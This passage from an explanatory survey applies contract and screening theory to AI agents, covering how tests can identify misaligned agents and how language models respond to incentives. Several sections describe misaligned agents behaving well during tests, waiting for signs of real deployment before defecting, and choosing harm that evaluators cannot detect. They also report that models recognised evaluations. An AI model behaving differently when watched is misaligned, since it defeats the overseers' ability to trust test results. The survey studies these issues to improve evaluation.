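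She can also discipline an agent with a memory. For R = 3, she makes each round 4/3 times as likely to be the real one as the previous round. A misaligned agent is then always willing to wait, and it behaves well until the last possible round. If the limit on the number of tests is high, that round is the real one only about a quarter of the time, so she again gets close to 0.75.

The table shows the highest payoffs Chen and colleagues derive for the principal as the number of available tests grows, assuming half of all agents are misaligned.

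| Agent's memory | Principal's commitment | R = 1, G = 0.5 | R = 3, G = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgets earlier rounds | Binding | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Remembers earlier rounds | Binding | 0.25 | 0.75 |
| Forgets earlier rounds | None | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Remembers earlier rounds | None | 0 | 0 |

The principal can screen a forgetful agent without committing to a rule in advance, because she would want to follow the rule anyway. After nine good actions she is almost certain the agent is aligned, and after a single bad one she knows it is not.

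Disciplining requires commitment. If the principal expected misaligned agents to behave well 75 per cent of the time, she would want to deploy them even after they failed a test. They would foresee this and stop behaving well. With R = 3 and G = 1, there is an equilibrium in which she runs two tests and requires the agent to pass both. A misaligned agent then behaves well half the time, which makes it worth exactly 0 to her. Ordinary equilibria may not exist when players are absentminded, so Chen and colleagues use a concept from Lambert, Marple and Shoham (2018). It requires each decision to be best given the agent's other decisions, as in Aumann's reading of the absentminded driver.

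The result in the last row of the table follows from backward induction. An agent that remembers can count the rounds, so after the last possible test it knows that the task is real, and if it is misaligned it takes the bad action. The principal will deploy an agent at that point only if she thinks misalignment is unlikely. Chen and colleagues argue that a clean record cannot make her more confident than she was at the start, so if she would not have deployed an untested agent, she will not deploy this one. The previous round then becomes the last in which she might deploy, and the same argument applies to it and to each earlier round.

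This argument works if the agent can predict the number of tests, but it appears to fail if the principal randomises. Suppose she can run at most one test, with R = 1 and G = 0.5. She deploys the agent at once with probability 1/3 and otherwise tests it first. A misaligned agent behaves well in the first round with probability 0.4 and always misbehaves in the second. Either action in the first round gives it 1/3 on average, so it is willing to randomise. Deploying at once and testing first each give the principal 0.05, so she is willing to randomise too. This is an equilibrium without commitment, and it gives her more than 0 because 60 per cent of the misaligned agents she tests fail. With up to nine tests, a similar equilibrium gives her about 0.246. This kind of equilibrium requires a limit on the number of tests that she cannot exceed, because otherwise she would secretly add one more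 in the round where she expects every misaligned agent to misbehave.

Backward induction cannot start with a forgetful agent, because the agent never knows that it has reached the last round. *Bargaining with Absentmindedness* (2025) finds the same effect in negotiations with a deadline. A party that remembers will accept a poor final offer, but a forgetful party may reject it because it does not realise the deadline has come. As a result, there is an equilibrium in which the other side concedes.

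Even when the principal can commit, she must commit to more if she randomizes the number of tests than if she relies on the agent's imperfect recall. If she draws zero tests, she must deploy an untested agent and expect the worst from it if it is misaligned. With a forgetful agent, she must at most reject agents that would have been worth deploying.

### Clues about which task is real

Real agents will often have some evidence about whether they are in a test. Chen and colleagues let the agent receive a signal in every round. They prove that a principal who can commit and run enough tests can still screen perfectly, as long as every signal that can appear in the real task also appears in tests with some minimum probability. A misaligned agent that behaved well with a probability above R/(R+1) after every signal would lose by being deployed, so one that gains from deployment must misbehave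 fairly often after at least one signal. If that signal keeps appearing in tests, the principal eventually catches the agent.

But she may need many more tests. Suppose the agent gets a hint in each round about whether that round is a test or the real task, and the hint is equally likely to be right in either case. The table applies their model to an agent with R = 1 and shows the agent's chance of passing every test.

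| Accuracy of the hint | 9 tests | 100 tests | 1,000 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hint | 0.08% | Below 0.01% | Below 0.01% |
| 90% | 39% | 0.1% | Below 0.01% |
| 99% | 91% | 37% | 0.2% |
| 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Clues that appear only in the real task are more damaging. Suppose a fraction q of real tasks contain an unmistakable sign that they are real, and the agent otherwise sees nothing useful. It can pass every test by misbehaving only when it sees the sign. Its average payoff is then qR − (1−q), which is positive if q is above 1/(R+1). For R = 9, the threshold is one real task in ten. If the sign appears in one real task in five, eight tests are enough to make the agent behave perfectly when the sign is absent, and further tests provide no information. If the sign is rarer than the threshold, screening still works. An agent that loses nothing by behaving well has a threshold of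 zero, so with enough tests it will wait for the sign, however rare it is.

Ordinary products already exploit such signs. Kovařík and colleagues describe HP printers that accepted other companies' ink during testing but rejected it after a firmware update timed to take effect several months later. A week-long test cannot reproduce a delay of months. Some computer viruses try to distinguish real targets from decoys set up by antivirus companies, which respond by making the decoys more convincing. An agent can also behave differently during tests without reasoning strategically. In an experiment with digital organisms, researchers tried to eliminate fast replicators by measuring replication speed at set times, but the organisms evolved to replicate slowly only when they were being measured.

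Kovařík and colleagues report that by mid-2025 some AI models in public use had correctly identified an evaluation, or even its purpose, in their written reasoning. Scores on benchmarks of situational awareness (how well a system understands its own circumstances) were well above zero but not impressive, and Kovařík and colleagues expected them to rise. These findings do not settle whether the condition for screening holds. A model may recognise a test without writing that it has done so. The findings also concern how often models recognise tests, while the condition depends mainly on how often a real task contains something that no test contains. A model can recognise 99 per cent of tests and still fail because it sometimes mistakes a test for the real task. It can also pass every test while seldom recognising one, if it waits for a reliable sign of deployment.

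The principal can make tests and real tasks harder to tell apart by making the tests more realistic, or by limiting the real tasks to inputs that the tests also cover. This is more difficult if the agent has access to the internet, where it may find the tests, or any other way to record what it has done. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall* (2026) observes that a sound evaluation requires the agent to forget whether it has acted in a simulation before.

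She must also be able to judge the results. Kovařík and colleagues add a third action to their model, in which the agent does as much harm as it can without any risk of detection. A misaligned agent then never behaves well, because it prefers this action and the evaluator cannot distinguish it from good behaviour. Aligned agents can also fail by accident. One that fails one task in a hundred this way passes all of 100 tests only 37 per cent of the time. A misaligned agent whose hints are 99 per cent accurate passes just as often, so a perfect record would not help the principal to tell them apart.

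Chen and colleagues note that a misaligned agent may behave worse if it knows that the principal will replace it with another that wants similar outcomes. The agent then has less to lose by failing a test, so it is easier to catch but harder to discipline.

### Simulating an agent before trusting it

A principal who can run an agent's program in advance may also use it to predict a particular decision. Vojtěch Kovařík, Caspar Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer have studied this in several papers. In the first, *Game Theory with Simulation of Other Players* (2023), one player can give up some of its payoff to simulate the other and learn exactly what it will do.

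Suppose a principal can trust an agent or walk away. If she walks away, both get 0. If she trusts it, cooperation gives each of them 1, while defection gives her -1 and the agent 2. Without simulation the agent would defect, so she walks away. Now suppose she can simulate the agent first, which lowers her payoff by 0.1, and trust it only if it cooperates in the simulation. In one equilibrium, the agent cooperates 90 per cent of the time, and she simulates it half the time and trusts it without simulating the other half. She gets 0.8 on average and the agent gets 1. As in the earlier game in which a follower gave up some payoff to look at the leader's action, she simulates only because some chance of defection remains. Walking away is also still an equilibrium, because if she expects the agent always to defect, she has no reason to simulate or trust it.

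*Game Theory with Simulation in the Presence of Unpredictable Randomisation* (2024) drops the assumption of perfect prediction. If the agent can make random choices that a simulation cannot reproduce, the principal learns only the probability of each choice. In the example, she would gain only 0.02 from trusting an agent that cooperated 51 per cent of the time, less than the payoff she gave up to simulate it. The paper still proves that the ability to simulate can increase trust and cooperation in this setting.

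Both sides may also be programs. In *Recursive Joint Simulation in Games* (2024), the players together watch a simulation of their own situation before they act, and the simulated players may first watch a simulation of theirs, and so on. This is equivalent to a repeated game in which the simulations take the place of earlier rounds. Two programs in a prisoner's dilemma could therefore sustain mutual silence even though they meet only once, if the chain of simulations is likely enough to continue. Repeated games can also have equilibria that are worse for the players than any equilibrium of the single game. Kovařík and his co-authors expect players to use joint simulation only if each hopes to gain from it, because each must first hand the decision to a program built to take part.

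## Do automated agents respond to contracts as the theory predicts?

A contract works only if the agent behaves differently when the payment changes. To test this on an automated agent, a researcher needs a measurable cost of effort, a choice the principal cannot see, a result the principal can see, and a rule that sets the payment based on that result. For a language model, the cost is usually the number of tokens (fragments of text) it reads and writes, and the hidden choice may be how many to use.

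Some researchers train an agent on rewards, so that the payments shape what it learns to do. Others describe the rewards to a language model in its prompt and record its choices. A third group measures how well models perform at different costs and calculates what a profit-maximising agent would choose, which predicts behaviour without testing it.

### Promises in a prompt

In *Artificial Effort*, Belotti, Coniglio and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic eight tasks that economists use to measure human effort, such as adding numbers or counting the zeros in a table. Each model attempted each task 20 times. A neutral prompt was the baseline, and other prompts offered money for correct answers, asked the model to behave like a human participant, or did both. Offering money had no detectable effect on accuracy.

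The models solved every addition problem without an incentive, so they could not improve there. They solved only a quarter of the sudokus, which left room to improve, but the offers did not help with those either. Belotti and colleagues capped each answer at 2,048 tokens, which limited how much more work a model could do on a problem. The researchers also never paid the models, which had nothing at stake.

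*Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that offering a small Mistral model money in the prompt raised its rating of its own motivation from 81 to 85. But its performance score fell slightly, from 5.11 to 5.01, and it used about 3 per cent fewer tokens. A model's rating of its own motivation is therefore poor evidence that a contract will work.

### Payoffs that define the task

A model will attempt an addition problem whether or not anyone offers it money. Malenfant (2026), in *Moral Hazard in Multi-Agent Language Models*, instead made the payoffs part of the decision. The model can answer a question of its own for a payoff of 0.35. Or it can give that up and pay a cost k to find out which option is dangerous for its partner. This secures a team reward of 1, of which the model receives a share α. The partner follows a script, so the model's own gain from helping is exactly

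α − 0.35 − k.

Helping benefits the team whenever 0.35 + k is below 1, but a model that maximises its own payoff helps only if its share is above 0.35 + k. If k is 0.10, for example, its share must be above 0.45.

Five models each made 3,015 of these decisions, at nine costs. Three switched near the predicted share. The table shows how often they helped when helping would slightly lower, not change or slightly raise their own payoff.

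| Model | Loses 0.05 by helping | Breaks even | Gains 0.05 by helping |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0% | 69% | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 15% | 100% | 100% |
| Nemotron-3 Ultra | 0% | 3% | 99.8% |

The other two models, Muse Spark 1.1 and Fable 5, helped more than half the time at every share. Fable helped in 98 per cent of the decisions where helping lowered its own payoff, although it always correctly identified which choice had the higher payoff. Opus helped in 46 per cent of such decisions overall, far more often than it did just below the threshold, so a single threshold only partly describes its behaviour. In their explanations, these two models sometimes acknowledged the loss and put the partner's safety first.

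The payoffs were only numbers in a prompt, so the three models that followed them may have been carrying out the objective they were given. Behaviour also depended on the set-up. When Fable played the full game without a scripted partner, it helped 56 per cent of the time when helping was free, but only 6 per cent of the time when helping cost 0.15.

Payoffs matter when they determine which behaviour survives. Malenfant also had a model review its own scored attempts and propose better instructions for itself. The scores depended only on the result, not on the work done to reach it. With Muse Spark, the procedure raised the team's success rate from 22 to 100 per cent, while the share of decisions to pay for information fell from 51 to 0.3 per cent. In this version of the game, the dangerous option always had the highest displayed payoff, and the new instructions relied on this pattern. In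 two versions where the pattern did not hold, success fell to 12.5 per cent and to zero.

### Agents trained on rewards

*Principal-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Ivanov, Dütting and colleagues, 2024) introduced a framework for agents that learn from payments over many steps. It builds on the Markov decision process, a standard model of a task as a series of states in which the chances of what happens next depend only on the current state and action. In each state, the principal offers a payment for each possible outcome. The agent sees the offer and acts, and the outcome determines the next state. The principal sees the state and the outcome but not the action, so each state contains a hidden-action problem.

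Each contract binds the principal for only one step. In one example, the agent chooses between two actions at each of two steps. One action costs it 0.8 and produces a good outcome 90 per cent of the time, while the other is free and does so 10 per cent of the time. A good outcome is worth about 1.56 to the principal. She pays the agent 1 for each good outcome, the least that makes the costly action worthwhile, and keeps 0.5 per step on average, or 1 in total.

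The principal would get about 1.06 if she could commit to offering nothing in the second step after a bad outcome in the first. The agent would then have more to lose in the first step, so a first-step payment of 0.9 would be enough. But after a bad outcome she would want to pay 1 again, so the threat isn't credible, and Ivanov and colleagues look for the subgame-perfect equilibrium instead.

Their algorithm alternates between the two parties. It starts with contracts that pay nothing and finds the agent's best policy, which specifies an action for every state and every possible offer. Then it finds the principal's best contracts given that policy, recalculates the policy, and repeats. In the last step the agent has no future payments to consider, so the first round finds both parties' equilibrium choices for that step. The second round does the same for the step before, and with T steps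 the algorithm reaches the equilibrium in at most T + 1 rounds.

In larger tasks, neural networks estimate the long-run value of each action by trial and error. The principal uses these estimates to decide which action she wants the agent to take, and a linear program finds the cheapest payments that make the agent prefer it. In tests on randomly generated decision trees, she faced an agent that responded perfectly to every offer. She came within 1 to 2 per cent of the best possible payoff, even though she aimed for the best action in only about 90 per cent of states. Ivanov and colleagues suggest that most of the errors were in states that were rarely reached or mattered little.

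Ivanov and colleagues also tested the method on the Coin Game, in which two agents collect red and blue coins on a 7 × 7 grid for 50 steps. An agent gets 1 for a coin of its own colour and 0.2 for one of the other colour, so the pair does best if each collects only its own colour, but selfish agents collect both. The principal's objective was to maximise the agents' total reward while paying as little as possible. After training the principal, they tested it with new agents that learned from scratch. These agents' total reward closely matched that of fully cooperative agents, and the payments came to just over 30 per cent of that total. The agents followed the principal's recommendations in 80 to 90 per cent of states. Paying out the same proportion of the total at a flat rate achieved much less, because it paid too much in some states and too little in others.

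The payments changed what these agents learned to do, so the agents had something at stake in the sense the theory requires. But their designers built them to maximise reward. The experiments therefore show that learning can find the equilibrium, but they don't show that an AI system with other goals would respond to payment. Training the principal also required access to the agent's value estimates, which she would not have if another company had built the agent. In the Coin Game, she could see the agents' actions, so only the decision-tree experiments tested hidden action.

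### Choosing a model and a budget

A company that sells answers from language models can save money by using a cheaper model or by letting the model work for less time. The customer sees neither choice. Sreenivas and Larson (2026), in *Contracting for LLM Delegation*, study a contract that pays such an agent a share α of the value of its accuracy. They assume that a model's accuracy after x tokens is

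q(x) = M(1 − e^(−k(x−b))),

where M is the highest accuracy it can reach, k is how quickly it gets there, and b is the number of tokens it uses before it produces any correct answers. If each token costs c, the agent's payoff is αq(x) − cx, and its best budget is

x = b + (1/k) ln(α/τ), with τ = c/(Mk).

The agent therefore buys more tokens when its share is larger. If the share is large enough, the agent may also gain from switching to a stronger, more expensive model.

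Sreenivas and Larson estimated M, k and b for six open-weight models (which anyone can download and run), using 2,962 competition problems from the MATH benchmark and 12,032 multiple-choice questions from MMLU-Pro, which covers many academic subjects. On MATH, accuracy levels off at 50 per cent for the Llama model with 1 billion parameters and at 82 per cent for the one with 3 billion. If their token costs are 0.005 and 0.02 respectively, the agent should switch to the larger model at a share of about 0.37.

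This threshold determines the contract. If the principal could choose the model herself, the best share to give the agent would be √τ, which is 0.23 for the larger model, and she would keep about 49 points of accuracy. But at that share the agent secretly uses the smaller model, so she has to raise it to 0.37 to get the larger one, which leaves her with about 45 points. If she settled for the smaller model, she would give a share of 0.14 and keep 37 points.

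Sreenivas and Larson used a bandit algorithm to test whether an agent could find these choices without knowing the formulas. The algorithm tries different options and increasingly favours those that have paid best. In each of 2,000 rounds, it received a random share, chose a model and one of 21 token budgets, and earned a profit that depended on the answers to 16 questions. The table compares the predicted and actual shares at which it switched.

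| Weaker and stronger model | MATH, predicted | MATH, learned | MMLU-Pro, predicted | MMLU-Pro, learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B and Llama 3B | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| DeepSeek 1.5B and DeepSeek 7B | 0.73 | 0.82 | 0.31 | 0.29 |
| Gemma E2B and Gemma E4B | 0.26 | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Llama 1B and Gemma E4B | 0.42 | 0.39 | 0.52 | 0.59 |
| Llama 1B and DeepSeek 1.5B | Always weaker | Always weaker | Always weaker | Always weaker |
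| DeepSeek 1.5B and Gemma E4B | Always stronger | Always stronger | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The largest error is about 16 per cent. A second bandit algorithm played the principal against an agent that had finished learning. It chose among 21 shares for 3,000 rounds and also settled close to the predicted contract.

The agreement with the theory is less impressive than it looks, because Sreenivas and Larson gave the agent's algorithm the mathematical form of the solution, in which profit depends on α and ln α. A version without that form showed similar trends but learned more slowly. They also ran each experiment with a single random seed, chose the token costs so that most pairings would have a threshold, and assumed that the principal could check accuracy at no cost. The language models that answered the questions had nothing at stake, because the profits went to the bandit algorithm.

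When language models made the choices instead, they did less well. Sreenivas and Larson gave three larger models the costs, the results of the last 20 rounds and the goal of maximising profit. All three chose the stronger Llama model more often as the share rose, but two of them often chose it when the share was too low to justify the cost. All three also set token budgets below the most profitable level. A principal relying on the theory would therefore have correctly predicted the direction of their response but overestimated their effort.

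### An agent that misjudges its task

The predictions so far assume that the agent knows what its actions will achieve. In the running example, a bonus of 2.5 is enough because careful work raises the chance of success by 0.4. An agent that thinks the increase is only 0.2 needs a bonus of 5. The principal can infer the agent's belief from its choices. If it works quickly for a bonus of 4 but carefully for a bonus of 6, it must believe that care raises the chance of success by between 1/6 and 1/4.

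*Contracting with an Agent Under Model Mismatch* (Yılmaz, Villin and colleagues, 2026) turns this idea into a method for tasks with several steps. The principal starts with a list of beliefs the agent might hold, all equally likely. In each episode, she draws one belief according to its current probability and offers the contract that would be best if the agent held it. She then compares the agent's actions with what each belief predicts and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. She can't learn anything more about his beliefs from the results of his actions, because those depend on how the task really works.

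The simulations used tasks with five states and three actions, and lists of 300 possible beliefs. Results are averages over 20 trials of 200 episodes each. The baseline was a principal who knew the agent's beliefs from the start. The principal identified the agent's actual beliefs when they were on the list and each episode had three steps. With one step per episode, she sometimes settled on wrong beliefs because some situations rarely arose. When the agent's actual beliefs were not on the list, the method did not reliably settle on any one belief, but the principal lost less if the list contained close alternatives.

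Yılmaz and colleagues also found that the principal did better on average when the agent's beliefs were wrong than when they were right. She can promise payments for outcomes he thinks are likelier than they are. For example, an agent who believes careful work always succeeds will accept a bonus of 2. He expects to gain 1 after his cost but gains 0.8 on average, while the principal keeps 7.2 instead of the 6.75 she would keep if his beliefs were right.

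These simulations test how the principal learns, not how a real agent responds to contracts, because the agent is a formula that always chooses the best action given its beliefs. The agent never corrects those beliefs, even after 200 episodes, and never chooses actions to mislead the principal. The principal also sees the agent's actions and knows its costs. Yılmaz and colleagues leave hidden actions and theoretical guarantees to future work.

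### Honesty towards one's own agent

A principal who delegates to a language model usually has to tell it what she wants. In *When Is Delegated Play Truthful?*, Dube (2026) concludes that she can gain by lying exactly when some other report would lead the agent to an action that is better for her than the one an honest report would produce. The most she can gain is how much better the best such action is for her.

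Dube measured this difference for 25 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. Each model bid for a client in an auction where the highest bidder wins and pays their own bid. The rival's bid was equally likely to be anything from 0 to 300, so the best bid was half of what the item was worth to the client. Dube asked each model for a bid at 25 reported values, 625 calls in all. To represent a safety restriction, he then applied a cap that reduced the part of any bid above 40 by 60 per cent, without telling the models.

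Suppose the item is worth 200 to the client. If she reports this honestly, the model bids 100, the cap reduces the bid to 64, and she gains 29 on average. If she claims a value of 380, the model bids 190, the cap reduces this to 100, and she gains 33.

Seventeen models always bid half the reported value, up to a maximum bid of 300. Reporting the true value to these models lost the client an average of 5.79 across five true values, about 15 per cent of the best possible profit. The most profitable report was 1.76 times the true value. For the other models, the average loss ranged from 2.2 to 5.8. It was often smaller because these models bid less accurately, not because honest reporting was better for the client.

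The results depended heavily on where the restriction applied. Dube gave five of the models a list of permitted bids that included the best one and asked them to choose. Four chose the best bid when the client reported honestly, so she had no reason to lie, while the fifth, GPT-4o, bid too high. When he instead told the models the formula for the original cap, two adjusted their bids almost perfectly, but the other three overcorrected and left the honest client worse off than if they had not known about the cap. A stricter cap, which cut every bid above 40 to 40, also made honesty optimal, but only because it ruled out the better bids. It lowered the client's average profit by 16.2, from a possible 37.5.

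Dube concludes that a restriction encourages a user to misdescribe what she wants if she can get the best result only by doing so. But once a model bids half the reported value, the size of the gain from misreporting follows by arithmetic from the cap that Dube imposed. The experiment therefore shows mainly that current models bid sensibly in a simple auction when told to maximise a client's profit. The models had nothing at stake themselves, and the study did not test their honesty. No human clients took part, so it remains unknown how many would discover the profitable lie or be willing to tell it.
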